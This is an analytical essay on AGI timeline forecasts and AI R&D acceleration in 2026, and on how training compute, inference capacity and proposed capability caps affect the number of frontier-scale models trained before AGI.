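The sooner AGI arrives, the less time other developers have to train large models of their own first. In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

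As recently as August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving before 2029 at only 50%. The biggest reason for the change was a report about one company.

### Anthropic's doubled pace

On November 5, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its researchers had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 key staff. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

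Scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to the main measurement Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause this, and guesses that the use of AI in research accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

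Lifland and colleagues convert this into an AI-driven speedup of 1.7, which matches 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale:

2^0.8 = 1.74

The same calculation gives 1.2 at the low end of METR's range and 2.4 at the high end. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Model gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup of at least 1.7 by November. The forecasters haven't worked out why the model was so wrong, so they also tried simpler methods.

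| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' self-reported speedup exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing research speedup per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
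| Keep only the full model's simulations with a 1.7-fold speedup today | February 2027 |

The dates are close together, but most of the methods use evidence from Anthropic, and all of them assume that the recent acceleration is real and will continue. The full model gives a later date when its simulations must also match a smaller speedup in May.

METR's evidence has serious gaps. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress, and growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. METR gives little weight to staff estimates that the newest model makes them up to 12 times as fast. It saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about the obstacles several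 times and isn't confident.

Still, METR had no obvious stake in this result, and Mowshowitz notes that its team hadn't expected much acceleration. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much. The evidence that Anthropic has sped up is fairly good, but the evidence that AI caused most of the speedup is weaker, and no one knows whether it will last another year.

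### How earlier forecasts have done

The project's best-known work is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), a scenario in which the AIs of a fictional company, OpenBrain, go from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median dates were later.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress had gone about 65% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this to 75% in July, and the project's August update put it at 70–90%. OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but the best score on a standard coding test in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%. The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data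 centre construction. The forecasters themselves estimated that AI's effect on the speed of research was only 17% of what they had predicted.

That objection was fair, but by METR's numbers the speedup is now five months ahead of the scenario. Either AI became much more useful to researchers within months, or nobody can measure its effect on research very well, or probably both.

The size of the largest training run matters more for the number of models, and it is well behind forecast. AI 2027's compute forecast has OpenBrain finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in May 2025 and one of 4 × 10^27 in February 2026. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess was that no leading company had done a substantially larger run than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 Astra, at nearly 10^27 FLOP, came out 16 months after the forecast had OpenBrain reaching that size. AGI forecasts have moved earlier even though the largest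 known run is more than a year behind schedule.

Most other forecasters also underestimated AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd scored predictions from the previous 18 months, including his own. He had predicted a best score of 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but the best score was already 94% in September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

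Company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd suggests that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. Most forecasters were right that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

Todd wrote the 80,000 Hours review that argued for short timelines, so he has some stake in the result, but the forecasting errors are too large for his choice of questions to explain. They show that forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve at tasks with checkable answers. They are weaker evidence about progress toward AI that can automate all white-collar work, since much of that work has no checkable answer.

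### Few large models or hundreds?

People who expect AGI by 2030 can reasonably disagree about whether a dozen very large models will exist by then or several hundred.

A few companies may pull away from everyone else. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's rivals are three to nine months behind. Dean projected that the leading company's share of the world's AI compute would rise from 5% at the end of 2024 to 20% at the end of 2027, and that the company would use most of its compute for things other than training runs.

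| Use of the leading company's compute | 2024 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 24% | 1% |
| Post-training | 16% | 19% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 35% |
| Running AIs that do research | 1% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 4% |

In these projections, the company's total compute nearly triples from 4 × 10^28 FLOP in 2026 to 1.15 × 10^29 in 2027, but the amount used for pretraining falls from 6.4 × 10^27 to about 1.9 × 10^27. In the scenario, OpenBrain has five main models but at most three base models, because it makes the last two models by training the third further.

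Dean also expected the leader to delay releases in 2027, because its best models would be so useful for its own research. Something like this may already be happening. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that between July and October 2026, Anthropic finished training three models that it has not released. A count of public models would leave out all three.

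The other possibility is that visible success attracts so much money that many developers can afford huge training runs. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. In Epoch AI's aggressive scenario, investors respond to this kind of growth by paying for a trillion-dollar cluster, and 56 models in one year come within a factor of ten of the largest.

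In both arguments, AGI is near and investors will spend enormous sums on it. The arguments differ in how widely that money is spread. To show how much this matters, the next table uses the earlier shortcut for dividing up training compute to estimate the number of new models above 10^26 FLOP in a year, for two training budgets and two degrees of concentration.

| | Training budget of 10^28 FLOP | Training budget of 10^29 FLOP |
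|---|---|---|
| Largest run takes half | 8 | 12 |
| Largest run takes a twentieth | 32 | 78 |

When one company dominates, ten times as much compute adds only four models. Spreading the same budget widely multiplies the number of models by four to six.

So far, most of the money has gone to the leading companies, whose compute has been growing faster than the world's total. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Other companies can still buy chips, but they are bidding against customers whose revenue multiplies every year.

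A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so an investor convinced by METR's report in November 2026 would open one in late 2028. If AI automates AI research in 2027, only companies that already have the chips, or can rent them, will have trained very large models by then. If AGI arrives in 2030, newcomers will have time for one round of construction. The aggressive scenario therefore fits AGI around 2030 much better than AGI in 2027, and someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's new dates should expect few large models before AGI.

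A rival might not need to train its own model. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights. Stolen weights would give a second country the capability without increasing the number of large models trained.

### One model, many copies

Once a developer has trained a model, the same chips can run many copies of it. To produce one token, a model does about two operations per active parameter, so the number of copies is:

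copies = chips × peak speed × utilisation ÷ (2 × active parameters × tokens per second)

Take an invented model about as large as GPT-6 Astra in training compute, with 1.7 trillion active parameters and 100 trillion training tokens. Training it takes 6 × (1.7 × 10^12) × 10^14 ≈ 10^27 FLOP, or about 14 weeks on 300,000 H100s at 40% utilisation. Utilisation is lower when chips run copies, because they spend more of their time fetching data from memory. Dean assumed 10% for OpenAI's customer traffic. If each copy produces 50 tokens a second, the chips that trained the model can run:

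(3 × 10^5) × 10^15 × 0.1 ÷ (2 × 1.7 × 10^12 × 50) ≈ 180,000 copies

The model's size doesn't affect this number, except through the length of its training. Training takes six operations per parameter for each token and running takes two, so the parameters cancel:

copies = 3 × (training tokens ÷ training time) ÷ tokens per second × (running utilisation ÷ training utilisation)

In the example, the chips processed about 12 million tokens a second in training. Running the model takes a third as many operations per token as training it, but at a quarter of the utilisation, so the chips can produce about 9 million tokens a second. That is enough for 180,000 copies at 50 tokens a second each. This is a rough estimate, because long documents add work and a copy reads text much more efficiently than it writes. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* handles this better by modelling reading and writing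 separately.

Developers can also run fewer copies of a model at higher speed. Dean considered 1,000 advanced chips of a kind that might exist in 2027, which could run either 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each. The fast copies produce about a fifteenth as many tokens in total, because chips work most efficiently when they serve many copies at once.

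For AI 2027, Dean estimated that the leading company could use 6% of its compute to run 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second in early 2027 and 600,000 at 430 by the end of the year. The summary rounds this up to about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed. These figures come from memory bandwidth, and the number of operations suggests that the first one is too high. Running 300,000 copies of the 10-trillion-parameter model that Dean assumed would take:

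2 × 10^13 × 230 × (3 × 10^5) = 1.4 × 10^21 operations per second

The 400,000 H100-equivalents set aside for the copies have a peak speed of 4 × 10^20 operations per second with 16-bit arithmetic. Even if 4-bit arithmetic were four times as fast, running all the copies would require 86% utilisation. At 8-bit precision and 10% utilisation, the chips could run only about 17,000 copies. The late-2027 estimate is easier to believe because Dean expected the model to have shrunk to 2 trillion parameters by then, so the copies would need about a quarter of the chips' 4-bit peak.

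Even the lower estimates imply a large workforce if the model can do a skilled person's job. A copy can work day and night all year, about 4.4 times as many hours as a full-time employee. Dean's summary implies that people think at about ten words a second, so a copy generating 50 tokens a second is nearly four times as fast. On those assumptions, 180,000 copies would do as much thinking as about 3 million people. The figure would be lower if the AI needed more words than a person to solve the same problem, as current models often do.

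Total output wouldn't grow in proportion to the number of copies. Dean kept research AIs at 6% of compute because a larger share would leave too few chips for their experiments. The copies would also share any flaw in the model, so a million of them could all make the same mistake.

The number of running copies of a model can grow quickly without new training. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing power. If AGI comes early and from few developers, the amount of AI work could grow severalfold in a year while the number of large models hardly changes.

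### If developers agree to slow down

The project's dates assume no deliberate slowdown, but Lifland and colleagues want one. They call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

The leading companies have taken much smaller steps. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress, and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported him. But Altman stressed that pacing did not mean stopping, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that month to work on safety and security. Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*.

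A six-week delay barely affects the number of models. If the largest training run grows 4.1-fold a year, it grows 1.18-fold in six weeks. With 15 models in every tenfold band of compute, an industry-wide delay would mean about one fewer new model a year above a fixed threshold.

On November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them as safety methods and human abilities improve. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better.

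Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that Pachocki had made a similar proposal eight days earlier without specifying the first limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) adds that the plan does not settle how the limits would be enforced or what role governments would have. Pachocki accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning.

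The effect of such a limit on the number of models depends on whether it caps compute or capability. Suppose companies agreed in 2026 that no run may exceed 10^27 FLOP, and total training compute would otherwise grow 2.5-fold a year. The table shows the number of new models above 10^26 FLOP.

| Year | No cap | Cap, with spare compute used for other things | Cap, with spare compute used to train more models |
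|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 2027 | 20 | 15 | 36 |
| 2028 | 26 | 15 | 91 |

As before, the numbers are probably too high, but the differences between columns are still informative. A cap could lead to more large models than there would be without one, all of them just below the limit.

The leading labs used their spare compute for experiments and serving customers in 2025, so they probably wouldn't train all the models in the last column. Most of the growth would have to come from followers. If the cost per operation keeps falling as it has recently, the cost of a 10^27 FLOP run will fall from roughly $600 million in 2026 to a little over $100 million in 2030. With the largest run no longer growing, followers could catch up in scale, and every model above 10^26 FLOP would stay within a factor of ten of the largest. Frontier-scale models could then become common even if the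 threshold is set relative to the largest run.

A fixed limit on perplexity would work differently, because better methods let a model reach the same perplexity with less compute. If pretraining efficiency tripled each year, a perplexity that took 10^27 FLOP to reach in 2026 would take 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP in 2028. Well-trained models above 10^26 FLOP would soon become rare, since almost any of them would break the limit. Models at the limit would become cheaper to train and more numerous. Raising the limit over time, as OpenAI suggests, would weaken this effect.

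OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that developers could agree to limit the yearly growth of frontier capability, and that models below a significant threshold should be exempt from such regulation. This limit would also restrict compute more than it might seem to. If it let effective compute grow threefold a year, and better methods already supplied that much growth, the largest training run couldn't grow at all.

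None of these limits would directly restrict the number of copies. Developers could run more copies of a permitted model on the chips they would have used for a larger one. If a limit were based on perplexity alone, they could also improve the permitted model's reasoning with reinforcement learning, which is one reason OpenAI wants other evaluations as well.

The limits would also have to cover enough developers. The White House Accord on superintelligence, which Altman cites as a basis for common standards, has six signatories, all American companies. President Trump called it "morally binding" rather than legally enforceable. Chinese developers are only months behind, so if they stayed outside an agreement, they could be the first to train a model above the cap.

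## What long timelines imply for the number of large models

If AGI takes until the 2040s or later, developers will have decades to train large models first. How many they train depends on why AGI takes so long. If AI disappoints its investors, few companies will pay for large training runs. If AI makes money but AGI needs ideas that nobody has had yet, there could be hundreds or thousands of large models before the first AGI. And if the largest runs stop growing around 2030, slower developers will catch up, and many models will be nearly as large as the largest.

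### A panel that expects AGI around 2050

The best recent survey evidence for a long wait is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It surveyed a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI will exist before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

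People often quote the 2050 date without the assumption behind it. Multiplying the experts' figures by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance doesn't pass 50% until the late 2050s.

The definition requires a commercially available system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, while costing no more than five times as much as human labour. A single occupation that is hard to automate could delay that for years. A footnote gives a different definition, which is better than top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, so it isn't entirely clear which milestone the dates describe.

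The question also asked whether most panelists will agree that AGI exists, which could happen well after AGI arrives. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised an earlier report after a critic explained an error caused by asking about the panel's future opinions.

The panel has also been too cautious about near-term progress. Its experts expected the best AI to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, but METR measured 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos before the survey had closed. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040, which is about 4% a year if spread evenly. AI helped solve two of these problems, Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis, in autumn 2026. These mistakes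 are a reason to move the panel's AGI date earlier, but not to discard it, because both forecasts were about work with checkable answers.

### If AI disappoints commercially

*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, from early 2025, describes a scenario with the slowest AI progress its author could make a good case for. In it, AI gets very good at self-contained problems with clear answers, but those are only part of most jobs, so productivity rises modestly. Breakthroughs as big as reasoning models come only every few years, and further progress depends on them. Investors pull back for a while, and by 2035 AI is about as much a part of daily life as the smartphone.

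Some of this already looks wrong. The essay listed signs of a faster path, including continued rapid growth in data centre spending and superhuman scores on FrontierMath. Spending has kept growing, and the best FrontierMath score reached 94% in September 2026. In the slow scenario, AI only doubles the speed of the labs' own researchers, and METR's evidence suggests that Anthropic is already close to that.

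The AI industry could still suffer a financial setback. The Arab News opinion piece *The long road to a post-AI world* cites a Federal Reserve report that AI-related debt issuance had passed $680 billion by October 2026, five times the 2023 total. It also cites a McKinsey survey in which only 37% of respondents said AI contributed to their operating profits. Customers can keep paying for AI for a while without profiting from it, but an industry that borrows this much eventually needs them to profit.

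A slump would slow growth in the number of large models but not stop it. About ten known models have probably passed 10^26 FLOP. If the largest training run stayed at 10^27 FLOP and developers released three to seven new models above 10^26 FLOP each year, the total would reach 50 to 110 by the end of 2040. Epoch AI's conservative scenario reaches 61 by 2030 because the largest run in that scenario keeps growing for longer.

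### Erdil's twenty years

Ege Erdil, formerly of Epoch AI, expects a long wait for AI that can do all remote work, even if AI keeps making money. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gives a median of about 20 years and a 30% chance of less than ten.

Erdil extrapolated revenue because no benchmark measures the ability to do remote work. He estimated that jobs people can do from home pay about $20 trillion a year worldwide, and used that as the revenue AI would earn once it had automated them all. Nvidia's revenue would reach that level in seven or eight years if it kept growing at the same rate, but growth like that rarely lasts. Internet companies' revenue doubled about ten times in the 1990s and, after inflation, at most twice more since. In Erdil's preferred forecast, the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles.

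AI revenue has grown faster since Erdil wrote. The next table applies his method to the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which passed $100 billion a year in July 2026. Reaching $20 trillion would take 7.6 more doublings (log2 of 200). The starting growth rates are Erdil's rough doubling each year and Todd's figures for leading AI companies in 2025 and 2026.

| Revenue growth at the start | Reaches $20 trillion with no slowdown | With Erdil's slowdown |
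|---|---|---|
| 2× a year | 2034 | 2060 |
| 4.7× a year | 2029 | 2041 |
| 8× a year | 2029 | 2037 |

The slowdown matters more than the starting rate, and nobody knows how strong it will be. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also extrapolates revenue, but only up to the creation of an automated coder, which a company could build long before it earned trillions of dollars.

Erdil's other main argument concerns the chips needed to run AI. He expects that AI will at first need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people it replaces. That makes the moment when the world's AI chips match all human brains a natural guess for the date. At 10^15 operations per second for each of 8 billion brains, the target is 8 × 10^24. The 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 could do about 2 × 10^22, a factor of 400 less. At 2.5-fold growth a year:

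log10(400) ÷ log10(2.5) = 6.5 years

That gives mid-2032, or late 2035 if growth falls to 1.49-fold a year after 2029. Both dates are at least nine years earlier than Erdil's median. The figure for the brain could be wrong by a factor of ten or more, but at 2.5-fold growth a tenfold error moves the date by only two and a half years.

His observation that AI revenue had grown only because companies were running more chips has held up better. In 2025 AI earned about $10,000 a year per H100-equivalent, no more than when ChatGPT came out. OpenAI's revenue at the end of 2025 came to about $11,500 for each of its 1.74 million H100-equivalents. By July 2026 the figure for OpenAI and Anthropic together was perhaps $15,000, if their computing power had kept quadrupling each year. That is an improvement, but it is still far from many times what a typical worker produces.

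Erdil also doubts that AI could speed up its own development much without more chips and real-world data. He gave a 10% chance that, within a decade, algorithmic progress would go ten times as fast for several months while the stock of chips no more than doubled. The doubling that METR found at Anthropic is well short of that tenfold speedup.

If Erdil is right, large models will be common long before AGI. He imagines a world in 2045 that spends $10 trillion a year on data centres, where a dollar buys 3 × 10^20 operations. At one-third utilisation, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would then cost about $1 million, which a university department could afford.

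### AI pays, but something is missing

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades, however fast the models improve. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which were transformative but still "normal" in their sense. They do not predict that models will stop improving, though they are often misread that way. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) warns that readers won over by disappointment with GPT-5 may have misunderstood the thesis.

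Narayanan restated this argument in a July conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026). He argues that better models lead to products, then to early adoption, and finally to reorganised workplaces, which is the slowest step. Factories took 40 years to benefit fully from electricity, because owners first replaced steam engines with electric motors and only later rearranged the building. In software, he estimates that coding and debugging were about a third of the work, so even if AI did that third instantly, an engineer would get through only 1.5 times as much work.

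He also argues that benchmark scores can conceal how unreliable an agent is. A score of 70% can mean that the agent always succeeds at 70% of the tasks, which is useful, or that it fails unpredictably 30% of the time on every task. His team found that over about two years, accuracy rose sharply but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

Narayanan exempts a break with the past, such as AI that improves itself, from the framework. His critics think that break is close. Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* reports that Meta's Alexandr Wang expects AI to automate all of AI research. Wang runs Meta's AI division and has an interest in saying so, but he partly agrees with Narayanan about the present. He says that in other fields models also needed context and specialist know-how, and that a lack of raw intelligence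 was not what held them back.

Narayanan's view includes no date for AGI. He thinks today's models could already transform the economy if institutions adapted, and that no single lab milestone will do so. On this view, the number of large models depends on ordinary business decisions. Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, writes that people who share this view prefer market indicators to benchmark trends. One such indicator, AI revenue, is currently growing faster than almost anyone forecast.

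Others think the models themselves lack necessary ideas. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen debates Abram Demski, who gives about a 50% chance of self-improving general intelligence by 2029. Benson-Tilsen argues that a powerful mind needs many algorithmic ideas, which evolution found through an enormous search and of which people have found few. Children mostly work out for themselves what a chair is and then learn the word, whereas language models start from what people have already written. He therefore considers success at familiar tasks weak evidence that a model could produce new ideas, and asks what justifies assuming that progress will extend to truly creative work.

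Demski accepts that the models he had used did badly on new problems and needed far more data than people. But he points out that developers have already changed methods twice when progress required it, first with training on human feedback and then with reasoning models. They can also keep trying however often they fail, and they only need to fix enough weaknesses for AI to take over the search for the rest.

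Thane Ruthenis's *A Bear Case*, written in early 2025, argues that no known way of improving AI is enough for AGI. He expected reinforcement learning to produce reliable tools where answers are easy to check, but to generalise poorly elsewhere. He still guessed that AGI was 5 to 15 years away, which is earlier than the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects. He made an exception for the possibility that AI "solved" mathematics, saying he couldn't predict what would follow.

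That exception may now apply. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reports that a week earlier, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035. Alpöge says he steered the work towards a promising approach and Claude then far outpaced him. For example, Claude suggested how to imitate, for whole numbers, a step that had worked only in a simpler version of the problem. In July, Narayanan had said that models seemed nowhere near making this kind of surprising connection.

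The proof is strong evidence that language models can have new ideas, though The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that "we've learned almost nothing mathematically" from it. It is weaker evidence against Ruthenis's main point, because software can check the proof line by line. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods to work for anything people can definitely test, including making better AI.

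Even if AGI needs a new idea, it may not be far off. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* considers how new the paradigm has to be, and lists as landmarks the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and reasoning in 2024. If AGI needs two or three more steps of that size, one every two to five years, it is 4 to 15 years away. *Beliefs and position mid 2026* (2026), a forum post, predicts that transformers won't become transformative AI but will help people find what does, within two to ten years. Expecting AGI in the 2050s because it needs new ideas therefore means assuming that those ideas are many or unusually hard, and that AI will be little help in finding them.

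### Why the yearly chance may fall after 2030

Many people who forecast from compute think AGI is more likely in any given year before about 2030 than in the years just after. Effective compute is growing unusually fast now, because companies are still able to multiply their spending. If nobody knows how much compute AGI needs, each order of magnitude is another chance to reach it:

chance in a year = chance per order of magnitude × orders of magnitude gained that year

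Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2026 spreads a 90% probability of AGI evenly over the next twelve orders of magnitude of effective compute, or 7.5% for each, and puts 10% on never. At the current twelvefold annual growth, effective compute gains 1.08 orders of magnitude a year, so the yearly chance of AGI is about 8%. If spending levels off after 2030, while chips improve by 50% a year and methods improve twofold, growth falls to threefold a year, or 0.48 orders of magnitude, and the yearly chance falls to 3.6%.

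In this example, AGI has a 32% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, and the median date is late 2035, about nine years away. If 2030 ends without AGI, the forecaster has to rule out the scenarios in which AGI was easy enough to build by then. The median then moves to mid-2040, more than nine years away, so the median wait is slightly longer than it was four years earlier.

Anyone who expects AGI to arrive late because it needs a lot of compute should accept a very wide range of dates, since when growth is slow, each decade adds few orders of magnitude of compute. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel doesn't seem to reason this way. Its experts' figures, after allowing for the 20% chance of no AGI this century, imply a yearly chance of AGI of about 1.5% until 2039, 1.8% in the 2040s and 1.3% from 2050 to 2065.

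That pattern is reasonable if AGI depends mainly on ideas or slow adoption. The number of researchers can keep growing after spending levels off, and the stock of chips for experiments will still be growing. But ideas get harder to find, and AI companies that stop growing may cut research first. The argument for a falling yearly chance is fairly strong, but only if compute is the main constraint.

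### Followers catch up when growth slows

Slower growth also changes which models count as frontier-scale. A developer's largest run is within a factor of ten of the leader's if the developer lags by less than the time the leader's compute takes to grow tenfold. That takes 1.7 years if compute grows fourfold each year. It takes 5.8 years if spending on the largest run is flat and growth comes only from chips providing 1.49 times as much compute per dollar each year. A company too far behind to qualify today could then qualify without shortening its lag.

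Slower growth also keeps old models near the frontier for longer. A regulator using a moving threshold of a tenth of the largest training run would have to watch about 51 models at 1.49-fold growth, compared with 21 at 4.1-fold growth, even though developers release models no faster.

The next table compares the reasons for a long wait for AGI. In the second and third rows, the largest run reaches 10^29 FLOP in 2030, as Nesov projects. In the second row, it then grows by a factor of 1.49 a year. Unless stated otherwise, the ranges assume 7 to 15 models in each tenfold band of size. The 7 is a guess based on the models identified so far, and the 15 is Kumar and Manning's assumption.

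| | Largest run in 2040 (FLOP) | Models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2040 | New models in 2040 within tenfold of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI disappoints, 3 to 7 new models a year | 10^27 | 50–110 | 3–7 |
| AI pays, but ideas are missing | 5 × 10^30 | 350–740 | 7–15 |
| The largest run stops growing in 2030 | 10^29 | 280–3,500 | 7–380 |

By 2050, the total in the second row would be 750 to 1,600.

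The third row has a wide range because it depends on what developers do with cheaper chips once bigger runs are impossible or not worth the money. At the low end, each band still has seven models a year, and developers use the rest of their compute to serve customers and run experiments, as they did in 2025. At the high end, they use all the extra compute to train more models. The high end is unlikely, since few companies want to pay billions of dollars for a model much like everyone else's. But a few dozen a year seems plausible if governments want their own models and old chips become cheap.

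Followers may not catch up. If growth stops because a few labs already own most of the chips, followers may be unable to buy enough, and a slump could bankrupt them before it hurts the leaders.

If AGI arrives late because it depends on an idea nobody has had yet, other developers may build their own soon after the first. A company that has the idea in 2027 might be one of only a few with enough compute to use it. By 2040, dozens of developers could already have enough compute, and each would only need to learn the idea.

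## How long a given scale takes to go from the first model to the hundredth

If the largest training run so far produces the first AGI, nobody else will have a model of that size yet. The time until a hundred models that large exist depends mostly on how fast the largest run keeps growing. Neither of the two main forecasts includes this estimate, so the calculation here is only an illustration, based on Kumar and Manning's pattern of about 15 new models a year in each tenfold band of size.

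When the largest run first reaches a given scale, there is no room above that scale for other models. As the run grows, the room widens steadily. If the run grows by g orders of magnitude a year, then after t years:

new models per year = 15 × g × t

total so far = ½ × 15 × g × t²

The half is there because the yearly number climbs in a straight line from zero, so its average is half its latest value. Growth of 4.1-fold a year is 0.61 orders of magnitude, which makes the total 4.6 × t². The hundredth model then arrives after:

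√(100 ÷ 4.6) = 4.7 years

The next table repeats this for slower growth. Its last column uses seven models per band, a rough figure for 2026 based on the models identified so far.

| Growth of the largest run per year | Years to the tenth model | Years to the hundredth | Years to the hundredth with 7 per band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1× | 1.5 | 4.7 | 6.8 |
| 2.5× | 1.8 | 5.8 | 8.5 |
| 1.56× | 2.6 | 8.3 | 12.2 |
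| 1.4× | 3.0 | 9.6 | 14.0 |

Because of the square root, the wait changes by only about 40% if the number of models per band is wrong by a factor of two.

### What happened after GPT-3

Only models above 10^23 FLOP have been around long enough for their number to get most of the way to one hundred. The table measures time from GPT-3 in May 2020, leaving out DeepMind's Go programs of 2017, which Kumar and Manning treat as outliers. The counts cover notable models with known compute. The first three are from Kumar and Manning, and the last is from Epoch AI.

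| Date | Formula | Counted |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | 12 | 9 |
| End of 2022 | 31 | 29 |
| End of 2023 | 59 | 54 |
| May 2025 | 115 | 84 |

The fit is good, but partly by luck. GPT-3 was already at three times the threshold. The trend would have crossed the threshold about nine months earlier, and counting from then would raise the formula's figure for May 2025 by about a third and its earlier figures by more. The result depends even more on which models are counted. If all 324 models that Epoch AI knew of are included, the hundredth arrived well before May 2025.

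The formula does worse at higher thresholds. For the end of 2024, 21 months after GPT-4, it predicts 15 models above 10^25 FLOP, but Epoch AI had found 24. For the end of 2026, it predicts 16 above 10^26 FLOP, but the likely number is around ten. Its estimates of the time from the first model to the hundredth are precise enough to distinguish five years from ten, but not from six.

### After the money stops growing

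The slowest growth rate in the table comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025). He calculated that the computing power of a leading training system would grow 160-fold between 2022 and 2026, or 3.55-fold a year, while its cost grew 2.35-fold a year. At that pace a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which he found just about plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he found plausible only if AI had become far more capable. Once spending levels off, growth comes only from better chips, which give about 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year. Repeating the 2,000-fold growth he expected between 2022 and 2028 would then take another 22 years.

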